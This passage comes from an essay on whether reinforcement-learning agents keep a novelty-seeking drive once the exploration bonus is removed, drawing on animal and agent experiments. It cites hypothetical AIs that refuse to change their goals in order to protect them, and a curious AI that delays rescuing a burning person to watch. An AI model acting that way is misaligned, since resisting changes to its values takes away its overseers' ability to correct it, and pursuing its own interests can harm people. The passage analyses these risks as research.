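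Separating exploration from the model that the designer wants to keep may limit any lasting effect of the bonus. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* takes this approach, and its final model did better than the untrained one even when the weight on novelty was very large. This is a weak test, since ordinary training without a bonus usually improves on the untrained model too.

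## Whether a trained agent keeps the drive

The experiments on language models did not settle whether a trained agent can come to seek novelty for its own sake, that is, to give up task reward for something new that can't help it later.

The main reason to expect a trained agent to keep the drive is an argument from animals. Natural selection couldn't reward animals for fitness directly, so it favoured proxies such as curiosity, which suited past environments but misfire in new ones. Training with an exploration bonus also has an outer process that sets the reward and an inner one that learns from it. A trained agent may therefore acquire a drive for novelty too, and keep it where novelty is useless. The claims about animals have much better support than the claim that training works the same way.

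### Rewards that stand in for fitness

The first premise is sound, because feedback from fitness comes too slowly for an animal to learn from. An essay in Asterisk lists play and exploration among the rewards that brains supply instead, and describes Steven Byrnes's theory of where these rewards come from. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem follows rules largely fixed from birth and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. Many details of the theory remain unconfirmed.

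*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* treats varied action as the objective, so on its view curiosity isn't a proxy. It argues partly that an animal with many separate rewards would need a higher reward to determine which one counts at any moment, then another above that, and so on forever. But natural selection could have produced a rule for switching between hunger and curiosity that works without a higher reward, which would avoid the regress.

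Proxies do misfire, as the kea's taste for chewing roofs suggests. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a human example. People were long satisfied with the story that an angry Thor throws lightning bolts, while students often find the real explanation boring, although it is far more useful. Human curiosity evolved long before science and hasn't had time to adjust to it. (The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.)

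### Where the reward is kept

An animal keeps its reward circuits for life. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer takes the place of natural selection, the exploration bonus takes the place of the reward circuit, and training takes the place of a lifetime's learning. When training ends, the engineer usually removes the bonus and stops the agent's learning. An animal treated the same way would reach adulthood and lose both the circuit that made novelty rewarding and the ability to learn from rewards.

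A trained network would resemble a curious animal only if it contained something that did what the circuit does. Some systems have this by design. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method in which an outer loop searches for good curiosity bonuses while an inner loop learns from them. An agent built this way keeps its drive because the purpose of the search was to find one. Byrnes compares evolution to an enormous search of this kind, but he doubts that anyone will build advanced AI this way. He expects engineers to write curiosity into the reward by hand.

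In Byrnes's theory, experience changes an animal's learning subsystem but leaves its steering subsystem mostly unchanged, so a mouse can't unlearn the rule that makes novelty rewarding. Further training can change any weight in an agent's network, including those that produce an appetite for novelty. That appetite would therefore be easier to remove from an agent than from a mouse.

Language models have usually finished learning by the time people use them. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current models don't explore out of curiosity, because a model in use is a fixed function from the text so far to the next token, and new observations change only its input. According to the paper, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions that should improve them further, and keep what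 it has learned after the text it learned from is gone.

The surprise bonus in CDE measured how unusual the model's own words were, so by this standard it did not reward curiosity. If the bonus had a lasting effect on the model, it would more likely be a tendency toward unusual phrasing than an interest in the unknown.

However, a network with fixed weights could still contain something like a drive. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills up, and that nobody can determine what goes on inside a network from its design alone. They say only that curiosity in such a system hasn't been demonstrated, not that it is absent.

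Some agents keep the bonus for as long as they run. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them as it acts, and chooses actions using intrinsic signals such as prediction error. An agent like this can keep seeking novelty without having internalised anything, because its bonus is still running, so its designer has to worry about β instead.

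### What the bonus leaves behind

An agent's drive to explore can persist after the bonus that produced it is removed. Suppose an agent has learned to value any new room at 2, entirely because of the bonus, and can earn 1 by working. If it keeps learning after the bonus stops, with a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate falls to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, so it goes back to work after four rooms. Freezing the agent when the bonus stops would prevent it from learning new faults, but it would also preserve existing ones, so the estimate would stay at 2 and the agent would prefer new rooms indefinitely.

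This agent may have learned something narrower than the desire for novelty it seems to have. For example, a robot might collect litter in an office building and earn a bonus for entering rooms it hasn't seen. During training, every unseen room is behind a closed door and most contain litter. The trained robot opens each closed door it passes. The sight of a door may trigger the movement, or the robot may expect to find litter, or it may want to see something new. Any of these would have earned the same reward in training.

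A test has to distinguish a habit of opening doors from an interest in novelty. If the robot has already seen every room and knows they are all clean, only the habit would make it open the doors. If a strange sculpture appears in an open corridor, with no litter near it, only an interest in novelty would make the robot go and look. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued more generally that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which need not be a desire for the thing the reward measured. This is only partly reassuring, because training on the task reward may also fail to produce a desire for what that reward measured.

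An experiment with virtual fruit flies shows that an agent's behaviour can be only loosely related to the bonus that trained it. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards and no task reward. Each fly made 50 million decisions, choosing between seven movements such as walking forward, turning or grooming. The researchers then stopped the flies' learning and put them on a virtual ball in darkness, copying an experiment with nine real flies.

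Nine of the 20 trained policies either never turned or turned in only one direction. Policies trained with DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing several distinguishable ways of behaving, matched the real flies most closely. Their preference for left or right turns varied about as widely as the real flies' did, and the network's internal activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

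Without further reward, the frozen flies kept doing what they had learned, but this doesn't show that they wanted anything. The darkness removed most of what could have been new to them, so a fly with a strong interest in novelty would have had little chance to show it. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), found that several standard curiosity rewards eventually left virtual zebrafish either always active or always passive. Real zebrafish alternate between the two, and only one of the rewards, based on a learned model of the world, reproduced this pattern.

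### Exploring as a means

An agent may also explore simply because exploring helps it. Nate Soares, in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, argues that people confuse the useful behaviour of investigating surprises with the drive that produces it in animals, and with the human enjoyment of discovery for its own sake. An AI that achieves difficult goals will need the behaviour, but it won't necessarily have the drive or the enjoyment.

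*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains how an agent could manage without a curiosity drive. A person who notices an odd patch of ground may dig there out of curiosity and find treasure. An agent with no curiosity could notice that checking oddities has often been useful, and adopt a policy of checking them when it takes little effort. Giving this agent a curiosity drive would be like giving a person a pill that makes them love opening car doors. They already open doors when they need to get in, and the pill might make them open and close doors when they have no need to.

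This kind of exploration can end completely. The essay describes a superintelligence that values only tasty cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once another experiment was no longer worth the resources, it might make the best recipe forever, whereas an agent that wanted novelty for its own sake would get bored.

These arguments are about what a capable mind needs, not what training gives it. In a footnote, the essay concedes that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. It also suggests that such an AI might replace a curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation. But elsewhere it argues that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because that would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued novelty for its own sake would have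 a reason to keep its curiosity drive.

Byrnes thinks that brain-like AI, which learns from scratch and has its own steering subsystem, will need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows too little to see why information is useful. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would investigate surprises because it had learned that doing so helps, just as people read boring books when they need the information in them. Byrnes thinks developers could probably turn the drive off at that stage, and he sees a danger in leaving it on. For example, a curious AI might hesitate to rescue someone from a burning house because it wanted to see how people behave when they are on fire.

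A commenter on Soares's essay doubts that agents need a separate drive even at the start. In the commenter's view, training on reward alone produces curiosity where curiosity increases reward, which requires an environment that is unpredictable but learnable, a memory, and a life long enough to make learning worthwhile. A fleet of robots that shared everything they learned might not need curiosity. Each robot could act on one hypothesis until the robot succeeded or broke, and the whole fleet would learn from the result.

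Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether reward alone is enough to make an agent explore. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, without an exploration bonus, to choose actions in slot-machine games and small grids. Each game repeated for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it, so what the agent learned early could help it later. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is play by an agent that already knows the answer.

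| Average episodes before the game changed | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Cutting the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also lowered the slot-machine score from 0.70 to −0.05, and cutting it to 256 lowered the grid score from 0.67 to 0.12. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. The scores alone don't prove this, because an agent that explored as much as before would also score near zero if it couldn't use what it found.

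When the researchers trained agents to value only the current episode, the agents did about as well on the slot machines, although the grid score fell to 0.41. They still varied their choices at first and settled down as evidence came in. Training had given later episodes no weight, so these agents weren't exploring as a means to a later benefit. Their varied choices seem to have come from uncertain estimates, which changed with whatever they had recently seen.

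Reward alone doesn't always make an agent explore. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods of this type never explore when exploring means giving up reward in the early episodes. It avoids the problem by training separate policies for exploring and for using what the agent has found. Rentschler and Roberts also leave Byrnes's claim largely untested, because their agents started with knowledge from a pretrained language model and learned from records of random actions instead of having to find their own training data.

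Evidence from human psychology is a poor guide to an agent that maximises r_task + β r_intrinsic. People often value an absorbing activity above anything they are paid for, and some conclude that an agent with both kinds of reward might also come to put the intrinsic kind first. Under the formula, this happens only when the weighted bonus is large enough, as in the example of the random display. People may not add up their rewards this way. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles they had been enjoying for free. After the payments stopped, the students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than before. In the formula, a temporary payment wouldn't reduce the value of the intrinsic reward.

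### Mice, people and agents in a labyrinth

Mice keep exploring even after mastering a task. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a home cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and let each mouse come and go freely for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water only at one of the dead ends. They learned the route after about ten rewards, yet they spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring. Mice with no water in the maze spent 95 per cent of their time there exploring.

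This looks like a strong drive, but the thirsty mice gave up very little by exploring. The water port stayed shut for 90 seconds after each drop, and an experienced mouse could run there from the entrance in as little as two seconds. It could therefore spend most of the wait exploring without losing any water. The experiment shows that exploration persists, but not how much water a mouse would give up to explore.

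The mice also searched well without needing a detailed memory of where they had been. They took about 83 attempts to visit half of the dead ends, while a perfect searcher would need 32 and a random walker about 139. A simulated walker with four simple biases, such as going forward instead of turning back and alternating left and right turns, was about 87 per cent as efficient as the mice, so behaviour that looks curious can come largely from rules about turning.

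Kauvar, Doyle and Haber (2023) made the first direct comparison between animals and a curious agent in *Neurobehavior of Exploring AI Agents*. They tested Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks out situations where its learned models of the world make different predictions, in a virtual labyrinth and in a room with new objects. Its behaviour resembled that of animals in some ways, but it explored the labyrinth far less efficiently than mice did.

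Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, built an agent that explored a simplified version of the maze for information gain but sometimes switched to seeking the water reward. With no switching, it learned the layout well but had no reason to return to the water. It reached the water fastest when it had a 2.5 to 5 per cent chance of switching at each exploratory step. With more frequent switching, it relied on a poor map and had little chance to improve it.

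Shilova and colleagues also trained the same network on the paths of real mice. When trained on paths from the more exploratory mice, the network formed an internal map like the exploratory agent's. This shows what a network can learn from a mouse's route, but not what the mouse wanted or how its brain represented the maze.

In *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people played a virtual version of the maze in which they could see only a step or two ahead. They collected about as many rewards in an hour as the mice did but, unlike the mice, stopped exploring once they knew the route. They earned money by going back and forth between the reward and home, so a detour delayed their next payment. Their stopping therefore doesn't mean they were less curious than the mice. A standard learning agent needed 100,000 steps to find the best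 route, even when given its coordinates, whereas a mouse makes about 2,000 choices an hour.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and agents in the survival game Crafter. People who made more progress tended to visit more varied states and to have more control over what happened next. Information gain, which has the best theoretical guarantees, was not consistently linked to progress. So even if training left an agent with a lasting, human-like drive, it might not be the drive that the agent's bonus was meant to produce.

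### What animal failures can't tell an engineer

Many of the animal experiments damaged or silenced part of the brain and observed what went wrong. This can show that the part is necessary for some behaviour, but not that a copy of it would be sufficient to produce that behaviour. For example, marmosets perseverate without orbitofrontal serotonin, but adding a variable called "serotonin" to an artificial agent wouldn't help unless the designer also knew what the rest of the marmoset's brain does with serotonin.

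Some apparent failures may not be failures. A pigeon that gives up food for useless information in the laboratory may be following a rule that helps it find more food in the wild. Popular Science's *Lab mice might be doing their own experiments* describes research suggesting that mice sometimes break a task's rules even though they understand them, perhaps to check whether the rules still hold. Experimenters had often dismissed such choices as lapses of attention. If an engineer copied a mechanism for suppressing these "errors" into an agent, the agent might never notice when the rules changed.

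Brains also keep learning after they develop, and several of the animal safeguards depend on this. A mouse loses interest in an object because its brain records each encounter. An agent with frozen weights can get used to an object only while a record of it stays in the agent's memory or context. If training left such an agent with a drive to seek novelty, it might treat the same object as new every day. Healthy animals don't do anything closely similar, because their interest recovers only partly overnight, and less each time.

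### An experiment that would show a lasting drive

An experimenter could test whether a drive persists by removing the bonus and measuring how much task reward the agent gives up for novelty. In a design based on the monkey experiments, the agent chooses on each trial between two familiar symbols that show exactly how much task reward they will bring. One leads to a picture the agent has never seen, and the other to a picture it knows well. The pictures have no later use. The experimenter lowers the task reward for the symbol that leads to the new picture until the agent chooses the two symbols equally often.

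The experimenter also needs a second agent with the same starting weights, training tasks and final score, but trained without the bonus. Suppose the familiar picture comes with a reward of 1. If the agent trained with the bonus accepts as little as 0.80 to see a new picture and the second agent accepts as little as 0.95, the bonus accounts for 0.15 of the reward the first agent gives up. Without the second agent, the experimenter might blame the bonus for a preference that came from the training tasks or the starting weights. The experimenter would need several such pairs, because two training runs can differ by chance.

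An agent might give up reward to see new pictures because it expects them to be useful. The experimenter can check this by telling the agent, or letting it learn, that a particular choice is the last one. An agent that explores only as a means to later reward should then give up nothing. If it still gives up reward, it has either a habit or a drive. Changing the kind of novelty helps to distinguish them, because an agent that gives up reward for new pictures, sounds and rooms has something broader than a response to a particular sight.

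The experimenter should freeze the agent's weights during these tests, since learning might erase the preference. The experimenter could then resume training on task reward alone and repeat the measurements. If the agent soon stopped giving up task reward to explore, that would suggest that a little further training can undo the effect. If it continued, that would be more worrying, because the training would have given it a reason to stop.

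A language model might have to choose between finishing a job and opening an unfamiliar file that the instructions describe as irrelevant, when each extra step lowers its score. Present models may have only a weak tendency to open the file. Amayuelas and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents came across useful information in their environment and failed to act on it.

No one seems to have run the full experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a related test, in which an agent chooses between actions of similar task value and should stop preferring the informative one when the experimenter removes its intrinsic signal. That result would show that the signal was causing the preference. If the preference survived the removal, that would indicate a lasting drive. Kutscher and colleagues froze their virtual flies after training them on intrinsic rewards, but the flies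 had no task reward to give up.
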